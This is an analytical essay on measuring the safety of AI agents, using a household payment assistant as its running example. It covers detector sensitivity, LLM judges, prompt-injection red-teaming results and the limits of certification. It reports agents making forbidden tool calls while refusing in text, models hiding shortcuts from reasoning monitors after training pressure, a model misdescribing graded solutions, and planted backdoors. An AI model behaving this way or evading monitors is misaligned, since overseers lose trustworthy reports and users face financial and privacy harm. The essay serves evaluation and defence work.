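| Cap | The plumber has received $700 today, and a further $400 invoice carries a late fee after midnight. | The same invoice, with $500 paid so far | The account's ledger for the whole day, covering every payment tool |
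| Revocation | The user revokes access when the assistant has paid two of three invoices, and the third is overdue. | The same invoices, with access still in force | The time of every email and payment over the following days |

Testers can make the personal-data check more exact by inventing a phone number that exists nowhere else and searching the outgoing mail for it. The search will still miss the number if the assistant writes it out in words.

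The twins prevent a timid agent from looking safe. It makes sense to score them in pairs, because an assistant that always pays and one that never pays each handle half of the cap cases correctly, but neither gets both cases in any pair right.

An easy way to check a whole set of tests is to run an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues did this with the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with customers. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response to them as a success. The do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated everyday tasks, reports the same check on 397 tasks, none of which the do-nothing agent passed.

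### Passes that show nothing

An agent may pass a negative test because the tool it needed for the forbidden action was missing or broken. Testers can rule this out by running a script that carries out the action with the agent's own credentials before the test, then restoring the system.

The agent may also have attempted a harmful action and failed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes WASP, a test in which attackers hide instructions in web pages. The attacks partly succeeded in up to 86 percent of cases, and Evtimov and colleagues, who built the test, called the agents' protection largely "security by incompetence". The next model may not have that protection.

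A test's scoring can hide an agent's attempts to cause harm. AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted text, counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's exact goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that an agent therefore passes if it tries to obey the attacker but sends the money to the wrong account. Testers should count attempts separately from completed harms.

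*Render Before Reading* also reports a case in which the agent stopped early. Under the default instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out an attacker's goal, but the logs showed that it often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. It did this less often when the experimenters told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. Asking may well be right in a real household, but the user would then answer, and a test that ends with the question doesn't show what the agent does next.

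Finally, an agent may pass because it refuses nearly everything. *AgentCanary* (2026) addresses this with up to three scores: whether harm occurred in the test system, whether the agent recognised the danger, and whether it finished the legitimate part of the task. If an agent missed the danger and only an outside safeguard prevented the harm, it can score well on the first and badly on the second.

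Empty passes also affect the number of trials. Suppose the assistant completes 3,000 clean episodes but reaches the payment step in only 1,000 of them. The upper bound on the breach rate is 1 in 1,000 for episodes like those in the test, but about 1 in 333 for episodes that reach the payment step. If a fault in the test system stopped the other 2,000 episodes, the second bound is the relevant one for deployment.

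### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Most safety benchmarks for language models score text, and a refusal counts as a pass. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models that refuse in words also avoid taking the forbidden action. The researchers gave mock tools to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in six regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Each field had seven scenarios that asked for something forbidden, most of them using jailbreaks, which are techniques for talking a model out of its rules. Two more scenarios asked for permitted data.

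The experiment varied three other things:

- The system prompt was neutral, contained an added safety instruction, or encouraged the model to use its tools.
- The request either named the tools or described only the goal.
- A gate was absent, logged forbidden calls without blocking them, or blocked them.

Running each combination three times gave 17,420 usable runs. A fixed program decided whether each tool call was forbidden. Another check searched the model's final reply for a refusal and for personal data that the experimenters had planted in the tools.

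Even with the safety instruction, in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs on forbidden requests the agent made a forbidden tool call and then refused in a reply that contained none of the planted data. Anyone who read only the replies would have recorded all 219 as passes. The gap between replies and actions was widest for GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged tool use. It gave 266 refusals that contained no planted data, and it had made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79 percent). For Claude under the same prompt, the share was 7 percent.

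The experimenters scored the reply that came after the last tool call, so some of these models may have looked up the records and then declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira count the lookup itself as a violation, but it would not break the household assistant's personal-data rule, which prohibits only sending the data. Cartagena and Teixeira also describe runs that would break this rule, in which GPT-5.2 blanked out sensitive values in its text but put the real values into its tool calls.

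The mock tools had no logins or permission checks, so the results show what the models attempted, not what would have happened in a real hospital or bank. The models tested are also older, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that safety training has mostly shaped what models write and has carried over only partly to how they choose tools, but their experiment could not test this explanation.

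Counting runs with no tool calls as passes also distorts comparisons between models. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests with the neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80 percent of runs, against 21 to 33 percent for the other models. But Claude called no tools in 74 percent of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 percent, so they attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools.

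Leaving out the runs in which Claude didn't use its tools may be unfair to Claude. Not using them is often the right response to a forbidden request, so the exclusion removes good decisions along with uninformative passes. The permitted requests don't help distinguish the two, because the experimenters scored them only on whether the model made a forbidden call, and a model that did nothing would also pass. They would have needed to check whether Claude completed the permitted requests.

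There is stronger evidence with DeepSeek that runs passed only because the agent did little. When the prompt encouraged it to use tools, the share of its runs without a forbidden call rose from 21 to 50 percent. But it also made fewer calls of every kind, and the share of runs with no calls at all rose from 7 to 35 percent.

With the neutral prompt, the gate blocked forbidden calls and cut the share of runs in which planted data reached the reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. A log of completed actions alone would have shown the improvement but not the continued attempts.

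### When the detector misses some harms

Suppose the harm rate is p and the detector catches a share s of harmful episodes. The probability that an episode contains a harm and the detector catches it is ps, so the probability that n episodes all look clean is (1 − ps)ⁿ. As with the zero-failure bound, setting this to 5 percent limits ps to about 3/n. Dividing by s gives the upper bound on the harm rate:

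p ≤ 3/(ns)

With a perfect detector, 3,000 clean episodes give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harm. If the detector catches only 40 percent of harms, the bound rises to 3/(3,000 × 0.4), or 1 in 400. That is the bound 1,200 clean episodes would give with a perfect detector, and getting back to 1 in 1,000 would take 7,500 clean episodes. If the detector catches nothing, no number of clean episodes gives a bound.

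The value of s depends on which harms occur. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of single oversized transfers but only 10 percent of cap breaches that the assistant splits between two payment tools. If the two kinds are equally common, s is 0.525 and the bound after 3,000 clean episodes is 1 in 525. Testers who don't know the mix should use the lower value, 0.1, which gives a bound of 1 in 100 that holds for any mix.

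A better detector can also make it possible to test for a rarer harm. Kaur's limit for a test of 100,000 trials was a rate of about 1 in 72,000. If a harm occurs once in 40,000 trials and the detector catches 40 percent of cases, testers would observe it once in 100,000 trials, which is below the limit. If the detector catches 80 percent, they would observe it once in 50,000, which is above the limit. Kaur says that when the number of trials is fixed, only a change in detection sensitivity can move a harm from one side of the limit to the other.

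### Measuring the detector with planted cases

Testers can estimate s with positive controls, which are cases known to contain the harm. They mix these with ordinary episodes and count how many of the controls the detector flags. The controls should pass through the whole system, because typing a forbidden transfer into a log tests only whether the detector recognises it there. Having a script make the transfer with the agent's own payment tool also tests whether the log records it.

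The estimate of s is uncertain. If the detector catches 40 of 100 planted cases, s could plausibly be as low as 0.30. Allowing for error in both s and the harm rate, with 95 percent confidence overall, raises the upper bound on the harm rate for 3,000 clean episodes from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 250. Even catching 20 out of 20 planted cases shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that s is above 0.86.

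Planted cases probably make most detectors look better than they are. The people who write them can include only harms they have thought of, and they often wrote the detector's rules too. Cases copied from past incidents include only harms that somebody noticed. Planted cases also tend to be short and plain, whereas a real harm may be one step among hundreds.

A real agent may also give a misleading account of what it did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes checking several solutions by Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had flagged as cheating. The flags were correct, although they looked like grader mistakes at first. The model had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. peralice calls the findings very tentative. A script that plants a forbidden transfer doesn't usually add a false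 explanation, so ordinary planted cases wouldn't test whether reviewers can be misled this way.

Testers can make the controls harder by asking a separate team or another agent to carry out the forbidden action and hide it. The resulting estimate covers only the kinds of hiding that the team or agent tried.

### Late harms and effects outside the log

Some harms occur after the testers have stopped looking. The assistant might schedule an email in the morning and lose its access at noon, and the email would still go out that night. It might save a wrong account number in its memory and use it a week later. The cap rule covers a whole day, so a detector that checks one episode at a time will miss a breach made up of three $400 payments to the plumber in separate episodes.

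*Mind the GAP* has a similar limitation because its program judged each tool call separately. Cartagena and Teixeira give the example of a model that queries a patient list and then a medication database. Neither query is forbidden, but together they can reveal restricted information. They cite experiments by Li and colleagues in which attacks built from individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

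Other effects never appear in the agent's log. If the assistant changes a setting on a web page so that a folder becomes public, the log may show only a click. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the state of the whole system after a task, including parts that the task gave the agent no reason to touch. For the household assistant, that means comparing mailbox rules, contacts, sharing settings and scheduled jobs before and after each episode. This comparison still won't show what a recipient did with an email after it left the system.

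If the recorded results contain no trace of a harm, analysing them again won't reveal it. Kaur uses the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to argue more generally that relabelling or combining results cannot add evidence they didn't already contain.

The shares of harms that get through each stage multiply. Suppose 80 percent of harms leave a trace before the testers stop looking, an automated judge flags 60 percent of those, and human reviewers accept 85 percent of the correct flags. Then s is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 0.41. Even if the judge flagged every harm that left a trace, s would rise only to 0.68.

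### Automated judges

People can't read thousands of long episodes closely, so testers often use a language model as the judge. These judges sometimes agree only modestly with people. Cartagena and Teixeira cite ToolEmu, an earlier test environment for agents, whose judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.478 with human annotators (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether judges' verdicts depend on how the safety policy is worded. They used agent logs that people had already labelled, and changed only the policy. Some rewrites kept the policy's meaning, for example by moving an exception to the start, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning was unchanged. They also ran the judges three times on the identical prompt so they could subtract ordinary randomness.

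Weng and colleagues tested four small models of the kind that developers use as judges. Rewrites that kept the meaning reversed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts, beyond the reversals expected from ordinary randomness. Between 18 and 43 percent of all reversals came from such rewrites on clear cases, where the verdict should not change. That share would probably be higher in ordinary use, because half of the main sample was ambiguous, compared with only about a tenth of the benchmark it came from.

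The judges did respond to the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32 to 71 percent of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. When the rewrites kept the meaning, a larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, reversed its verdicts no more often than ordinary randomness would explain, but 31 percent of its reversals were still on clear cases.

A measured value of s therefore applies to one judge with one version of the rules, and testers need to measure it again if they reword the rules. They can raise s by running the judge with several equivalent wordings and sending an episode to a person if any version flags it, but this also produces more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of 3,000 episodes, reviewers get about 60 false alarms. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, those episodes would include only about three real harms, and a tired reviewer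 could easily dismiss one.

### When training makes the record quieter

Training can also make a detector less sensitive. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training in which an agent earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Suppose breaking a rule earns an extra reward g, and detection costs c. Breaking the rule then pays on average whenever

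g > sc

If the monitor catches 40 percent of violations and the penalty is twice the extra reward, the expected penalty is 0.8 times the extra reward, so training favours the violation, and favours undetected violations even more. Baum concludes that further training can make an agent better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often real training has that result.

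Google has measured a related effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the detailed figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

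During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but solutions showed 26 percent more signs of shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

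Anyone who monitored this model by searching its reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have seen an apparent improvement while its behaviour got worse. Such a search could have caught at most 89 percent of shortcuts at the start and 64 percent at the end. If the signs in the solutions measure shortcuts fairly, shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention became about four times as common.

This was a small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures may not carry over to released systems. But they fit an earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), which reported that strong training pressure on written reasoning led agents to hide their intentions and keep cheating, although light pressure could make them more capable and better aligned. Several of the properties that allow monitors to catch an agent are also weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming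 harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Google cites its case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The case also gives testers a reason to keep at least one detector out of training and to remeasure s whenever the developer retrains the model.

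## What failed attacks show

A clean record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about how an agent will behave when someone tries to misuse it. Suppose the household assistant pays every invoice correctly except those with one odd layout, which appears in one email in a million. The household will probably never see a mistake. But a thief who discovers the layout will use it in every email, raising the harm rate from one in a million in ordinary use to nearly 100% under attack.

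Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. An attacker can keep trying against an assistant that reads every email it receives, so the useful measure is the probability that the attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, or with a given amount of time or money.

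The formula is only a guide, because attacks differ and attackers learn. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes trying five malicious tasks on an agent 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25. If every attack had a 57 percent chance on each attempt, almost all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so the agent must have resisted some far more reliably than others. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula suggests.

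### The claim a failed attack supports

Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its faults. A campaign is one organised attack, from the first probe to the last. When a campaign fails, the result supports a claim about attackers like those in the test, and the claim should name the attackers, their access, their effort and the outcome they were trying to cause. For the household assistant it might be:

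Four professional testers each spent 40 hours trying to make the assistant pay one recipient more than $1,000 in a day, and none succeeded. The testers could send email to the inbox and read the replies.

This is much weaker than the claim that nobody with access to the inbox can break the cap.

Access to information about a defence can change an attack's success rate a good deal. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to attack a defence called MELON. The search succeeded in 76 percent of cases without any information about the defence, and in 95 percent with access to its paper and code.

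An attack can be recorded as a failure even though the agent took the harmful action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) usually counts an attack as successful only if the agent also concealed the action from the user in its final reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, so its reported success rate was 8.5 percent. The 16 percent figure is the relevant one for harms such as lost money, which occur whether or not the agent conceals them.

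If nobody defines a successful attack beforehand, people will argue afterwards about whether one occurred. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### How much a failed campaign is worth

Kaur extends the likelihood ratio for clean records to attacks. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign finds harm in an unsafe agent, and q₀ the probability that it finds harm in an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the agent is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds:

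|log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

| q₁ | q₀ | Bits from one failed campaign | Probability that the agent is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 3.32 | 9% |

If attackers succeed against 90 percent of unacceptable agents and 10 percent of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that an agent is unacceptable to a ninth of their previous value. Matching this with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if the unacceptable harm rate is 0.1 percent and the acceptable rate is half that. If attackers instead succeed against 85 percent of acceptable agents, a failure is weak evidence because they usually succeed against both kinds. Five such failures provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than the 3.17 bits from a single failure in the first case.

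The last row of the table shows that a failure can be informative even when the difference between q₁ and q₀ is small. These attackers fail against 1 percent of unsafe agents and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so a failure is ten times as likely if the agent is acceptable. Such a test would still be a poor way to choose agents, because it would reject nine out of ten acceptable ones. A successful attack would also be weak evidence, raising the odds that the agent is unsafe by only a tenth.

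### Counting campaigns and measuring attackers

A hundred probes count as one trial if an expert chooses each one based on the results of the last. If the expert never thinks of the assistant's second payment tool, all hundred probes will miss it. Kaur warns that counting the probes separately is the easiest way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour. A new trial needs a fresh start, with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes, so four testers who compare findings every evening have run only one trial.

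Testers can estimate q₁ by attacking an agent already known to be unsafe, which serves as a positive control. For the household assistant, this could be an old version that thieves have fooled. If 18 of 20 new campaigns succeed against it, the estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.72. With q₀ at 0.1, that lower value would reduce the evidence from one failed campaign from 3.17 bits to about 1.7. Kaur says laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

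q₀ is harder to estimate because testers need agents they already know to be acceptable. If they can only show that q₀ is below some value, they can use that value in the formula to get a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence is.

Nasr and colleagues provide something close to a positive control. Human competitors collectively broke every one of a selected set of scenarios and defences. The automated search broke 69 percent, so it missed 31 percent of the cases known to have a weakness. Even if the search could never break an acceptable agent, its failure to break a given agent would provide only about 1.7 bits of evidence that the agent is acceptable.

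Failed attacks by weaker attackers provide much less evidence. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier automated attackers, which learn by trial and error, found no successful attacks against frontier models. Their q₁ against those models is close to zero, so a developer who used them would get a clean result that provides almost no evidence of safety. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* gives the same reason for making its test attacks as strong as possible.

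### Why attack success rates mislead

Developers usually summarise red teaming as an attack success rate, the share of attacks or goals that succeeded. This rate corresponds at best to q₁ and leaves out q₀. Reports often leave out the budget as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported 89 percent success for one way of eliciting forbidden answers and 31 percent for another. The 89 percent came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31 percent from judging a single response, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. In their own experiment, they asked an older model each plain harmful question 50 times, with its randomness turned up. At least one response counted as harmful for 83 percent of the questions. The best specialised method in an earlier study had scored 88 percent with about as many attempts, though with a different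 judge.

The judge's errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In another of their examples, attacks succeed against both systems half the time, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. The first system appears to fail 60 percent of the time and the second 46 percent, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first and misses more harms on the second.

The attack success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of those submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions.

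Different attack budgets can change which model looks safest. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that closed frontier models ranked differently under single messages than under longer conversations. *SIR* (2026) recommends also reporting how many attempts an attacker needs before the first success, since this number may differ greatly between two agents with the same final attack success rate. Few developers publish such figures. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one reported how attack success grew from 1 attempt to 200.

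### The experiments of 2025

Most attacks on agents in these experiments were prompt injections, which are instructions an outsider places in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

The largest public test took place in March and April 2025 on the security company Gray Swan's platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their own rules. The agents used 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, including shopping and medical records. The competitors made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. Instructions placed in outside material succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for direct requests in the chat.

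The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. One query produced a violation on 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100 percent for most models. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of working attacks, and one without it would do worse. But attackers share what works, so a developer can't assume that the next attacker will lack such a collection.

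CAISI had compared new attacks with existing ones in January 2025. It used the AgentDojo benchmark and an agent built on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of office tasks, and the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks that hadn't been used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, messaging and banking settings.

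CAISI also warns against averaging attack success rates across tasks that differ in harm. Its five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A low success rate for the ransom attack may matter more than a high one for the email.

Nasr and colleagues repeated this kind of test on 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it, gave it a lot of computing power and checked the successes by hand. The attacks then succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. The benchmarks differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences, but they show that the original rates were near zero mostly because the attacks were weak.

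### Where things stood in late 2026

The second Gray Swan competition, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, had 464 participants and 13 models. Attackers succeeded against every model, with rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the scenarios were different and attackers now usually had to conceal what they had done.

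Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because the competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers would seldom know so much, but they might be more skilled than the competitors or have better software, which the bound doesn't account for.

They also took attacks that had succeeded against one model and replayed them on others. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, but no attack taken from Qwen3 VL, a weak model, worked on Opus 4.5. Replaying attacks from weak models is therefore a poor way to test a strong one.

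Revising an attack can make it far more effective. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live websites and tried them on web-browsing agents. The injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. After a program revised them in response to each agent's behaviour, they succeeded 79 percent of the time on average, and 95 percent against the weakest agent.

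By autumn 2026, attacks replayed from competitions succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved. In each of 100 scenarios, they had 16 AI agents work in teams, exchange notes and send up to 320 queries to the target. The agents tried to make the target call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the number of scenarios in which the target resisted the first 150 queries.

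| Model running the attack | Target: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Target: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 87 |

With the full 320 queries, the strongest attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of the 100 scenarios.

The Gemini 3.8 Flash row shows how a positive control can mislead. This attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 89 scenarios, so a tester who used that model as the control would have estimated q₁ at about 0.9. But the control was much easier to break than the agent under test, Gemini 4 Argon. The same attacker broke Argon in no scenarios, including the 13 in which the stronger attacker succeeded with the same number of queries. The zero-failure formula would have given an upper bound of about 3 percent, which was accurate for that attacker in scenarios like these but far too low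 for the stronger one.

The experiment also shows why shared notes matter when counting campaigns. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the strongest attacker failed in 35 of the 100 scenarios when it started each one without saved strategies, but in only 5 when it could carry successful strategies from one scenario to the next. Carrying strategies over made the 100 scenarios parts of one long campaign.

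These results don't measure how often an attacker could steal money. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models, and many of the target actions were harmless. A model that can be tricked into recording a blood pressure reading might still refuse to empty a bank account. However, steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together.

### Assurance or fault-finding

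Security researchers disagree about whether a failed attack can provide assurance or whether red teaming is useful only for finding faults. Nasr and colleagues take the stricter view that tests can never prove a defence robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". In cryptography, a claim of security covers every attacker with a given amount of computing power, so testing against a finite number of attackers cannot establish it.

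The history of published defences supports them, as does the problem of coverage. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that a test which omits one way of constructing an attack can overstate robustness, even if it adapts well within the ways it includes. The second competition also gives some support, since the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off. But competitors often reused an attack that had worked, so the steady rise doesn't mean that they kept finding new faults.

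The case for assurance is that failed attacks can still distinguish better agents from worse ones. In the second competition, the most vulnerable model failed 17 times as often as the most robust. The models' ranking stayed largely stable, and the number of people attacking each model didn't explain it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such results can help users choose between models. With Kaur's formula, failed attacks can also be evidence about a single agent, provided that somebody has measured the attackers.

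The high cost of attacks can also provide some assurance. Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that no model is completely immune and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. A thief who can take at most $1,000 from a household has no reason to spend $20,000 attacking that household alone, but may be able to use the same attack on thousands of others. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models.

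The strict view is right about claims that cover every possible attacker. A failed campaign can still justify confidence about attackers no stronger than the testers, but only as of the date of the test. Gemini 4 Argon's perfect results against three attacking models became much less reassuring once a better attacking model was available. Developers who rely on failed attacks therefore need to repeat them with each new generation of attacking models, even if their own agent hasn't changed.

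### After a fault is fixed

When an attack succeeds, developers usually retrain the model or add a filter, then try the attack again. One failed replay is weak evidence that the fix worked, because Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when repeated on the unchanged model. Five failed replays in a row are stronger evidence. If the fix had no effect, an attack that works half the time would fail all five only about 3 percent of the time.

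Enough replays can show that one attack has stopped working, but not that similar attacks have. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that trained models on known attacks. For one, the reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2 percent, and their adapted attack raised it to 96 percent. The other two defences failed in every case. Nasr and colleagues cite better results from image recognition, where developers generated new attacks against the model throughout its training, although this protected only against the kinds of attack used in training. Google DeepMind reports that training Gemini on evolving attacks significantly lowered the attacks' success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks.

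To check a fix better, testers withhold some of the successful attacks from the people who write it and replay them once the fix is in place. They then start a new campaign with attackers who know how the fix works. They also rerun the permitted version of each case, because an assistant that no longer pays any plumber would pass every replay.

Comparing the faults that two separate teams find can also give a rough idea of how many remain. If the teams find mostly the same faults, there may be few left, although both may have found only the easy ones. If they find no faults in common, there are probably many more.

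The type of fix also matters. Suppose the testers broke the daily cap by getting the assistant to use a second payment tool whose transfers weren't counted toward it. Training the assistant to distrust emails like theirs leaves those transfers uncounted, so a differently worded email may succeed. If the developer instead has a gate count transfers from both tools and block any payment that would push the total over the cap, the email's wording no longer matters for that route.

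## From test conditions to deployment conditions

Every upper bound calculated so far applies to episodes like those in the test. Let Q, the test distribution, give the probability of each situation in the tests, and let P, the deployment distribution, give its probability in real use. Testers measure the harm rate under Q, but the household wants to know the rate under P.

Suppose the household assistant pays 3,000 typed test invoices, one per episode, without breaking the cap. The upper bound under Q is then 1 in 1,000. At home, 30 percent of invoices are photographs of paper bills, and the assistant misses the decimal point in every one, so a $45 bill becomes a $4,500 payment. It therefore breaks the cap in 30 percent of episodes, and another million tests with typed invoices would not reveal the problem.

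As Kaur states in general terms, the situations in which an agent does harm can be extremely rare under Q and almost certain to come up under P. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that testers seldom drove in snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. Finding no harmful actions under Q is therefore compatible with any rate of them under P, unless an assumption links the two. Including a few dangerous cases among the possible test cases may not help much, because the sample may contain none of them. If photographs made up 1 in 10,000 test invoices, 3,000 episodes would have a 74 percent chance of containing no photographs.

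Kaur also compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries, and a second measure gave almost the same result. So the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They might still represent real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

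### Two agents with the same test record

Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, turns this problem into an argument about agents. It has three premises:

1. The tester sees only how the agent behaves in situations that the test can reach.
2. Deployment includes dangerous situations that the test cannot reach.
3. Nothing the tester knows about the agent rules out different behaviour in those situations.

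An agent could behave exactly like a safe one in every situation the test can reach, but do harm in all the dangerous situations, which the test can't reach. Like the two assistants that differed only on an untested invoice number, the two agents would produce the same test transcripts with the same probabilities. If the dangerous situations make up 30 percent of deployment, the safe agent has a harm rate of zero and the other a rate of 30 percent. Any estimate based on the transcripts would be the same for both, so it would be wrong by at least 15 percentage points for one of them.

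The test may also reach the dangerous situations, but rarely. If each episode reaches them with probability e, the chance that n episodes all miss them is (1 − e)ⁿ, and Liu shows that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/e episodes. Srivastava, who proves closely related results, gives a lower limit on the error that remains. If the deployment harm rates of the two agents differ by D, then any method of estimating the rate from n test episodes has an average error, for at least one of the agents, of at least

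(D/4) × (1 − e)ⁿ

If D is 30 percent, e is 1 in 10,000 and there are 3,000 episodes, that is 5.6 percentage points. A tester who reported the usual upper bound of 0.1 percent would see no sign of a problem.

The second premise, that tests can't reach some dangerous situations, is hard to deny for an agent. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training data might come close to matching the real use of a chatbot that answers single questions, but that an agent's possible histories multiply with every step. Testing faces the same problem, since an assistant with five possible actions at each step can take 20 steps in about 95 trillion ways. Most untested histories are harmless because they differ from tested ones only in details, such as which newsletter the assistant opened first, but a tester can rarely show that all of them are harmless.

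Most of the disagreement should be about the third premise. A programmer can write any exception into a program, whereas a trained model usually treats similar inputs similarly, which is why tests can predict its behaviour at all. But trained models can also behave differently in deployment. If Summer Yue's diagnosis is right, the agent that deleted her emails had behaved well for weeks because her toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Researchers have also planted backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, in language models. Liu's unsafe twin is therefore a real possibility, but the argument doesn't establish how likely it is that a particular agent is one.

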